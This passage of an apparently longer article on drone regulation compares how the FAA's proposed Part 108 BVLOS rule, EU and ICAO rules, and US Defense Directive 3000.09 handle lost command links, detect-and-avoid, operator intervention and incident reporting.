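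Under the proposal summarised in the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, operators would have to ensure adequate radio coverage where they fly and have procedures for losing communication with a drone. Manufacturers would test their aircraft against standards agreed by industry, and operators would need FAA approval for each area. The fact sheet does not prescribe a manoeuvre or a time limit. This leaves room for different procedures over a city and a wheat field, but it could also prolong the variation that Fern and colleagues describe as an obstacle to routine flights.

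The proposal would also require a drone that has lost its link to stay at or below 400 feet (about 122 metres) above the ground. In the ridge example, the antenna could reach the drone only above 120 metres, so the drone could reconnect only within a band about 2 metres deep. Under this limit, a climb to reconnect would often be too small to help.

The drone would also need equipment to detect and avoid other aircraft automatically, but only those that broadcast their position. Under some conditions, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast would have to give way to the drone. Their pilots would have difficulty seeing a small drone, and its operator could not steer it aside without a link. According to AVweb, the FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January 2026, and Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, later reported gaps in the FAA's planning for communication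 and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

The proposal may also limit what people can do while the link works. Pilot Institute, a training company, says "simplified user interaction" would restrict how far flight coordinators can intervene and reduce the need for a pilot to stay involved. The term appears in the list of abbreviations in FR Tracker's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025), a copy of the proposal, but Pilot Institute's reading is weak evidence of what the rule would forbid. The FAA summary says coordinators would oversee flights and intervene if necessary to keep them safe. If coordinators can send only high-level commands, they lose less control when the link fails, because the aircraft was already doing most of the flying. They would also have fewer ways to correct an aircraft that was flying incorrectly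 once the link returned.

Other authorities' requirements are similarly general. The European Union's 2019 regulation on drone design requires several classes of small drone to have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link, or else to end the flight in a way that reduces the danger to others. A 2012 amendment to the rules of the air of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, requires operators to describe their procedures for a failed command link when they ask permission to fly a remotely piloted aircraft into another country.

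US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, not routes. The original 2012 version, which the Department reissued in 2023, required that if semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles lost communications, they could not select and attack targets that an authorised person had not already chosen. The same principle would allow a search drone to fly home without a link but not to decide by itself to land beside someone.

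Part 108 would also require operators to report losses of control or communication to the FAA, along with unplanned landings and malfunctions that take a drone into unauthorised areas. These reports could show how often drones lose their links and how often they then fail to follow their procedures. They would help in choosing a timer only if they also included how long each interruption lasted, and the FAA's summary does not list duration among the details operators must provide.
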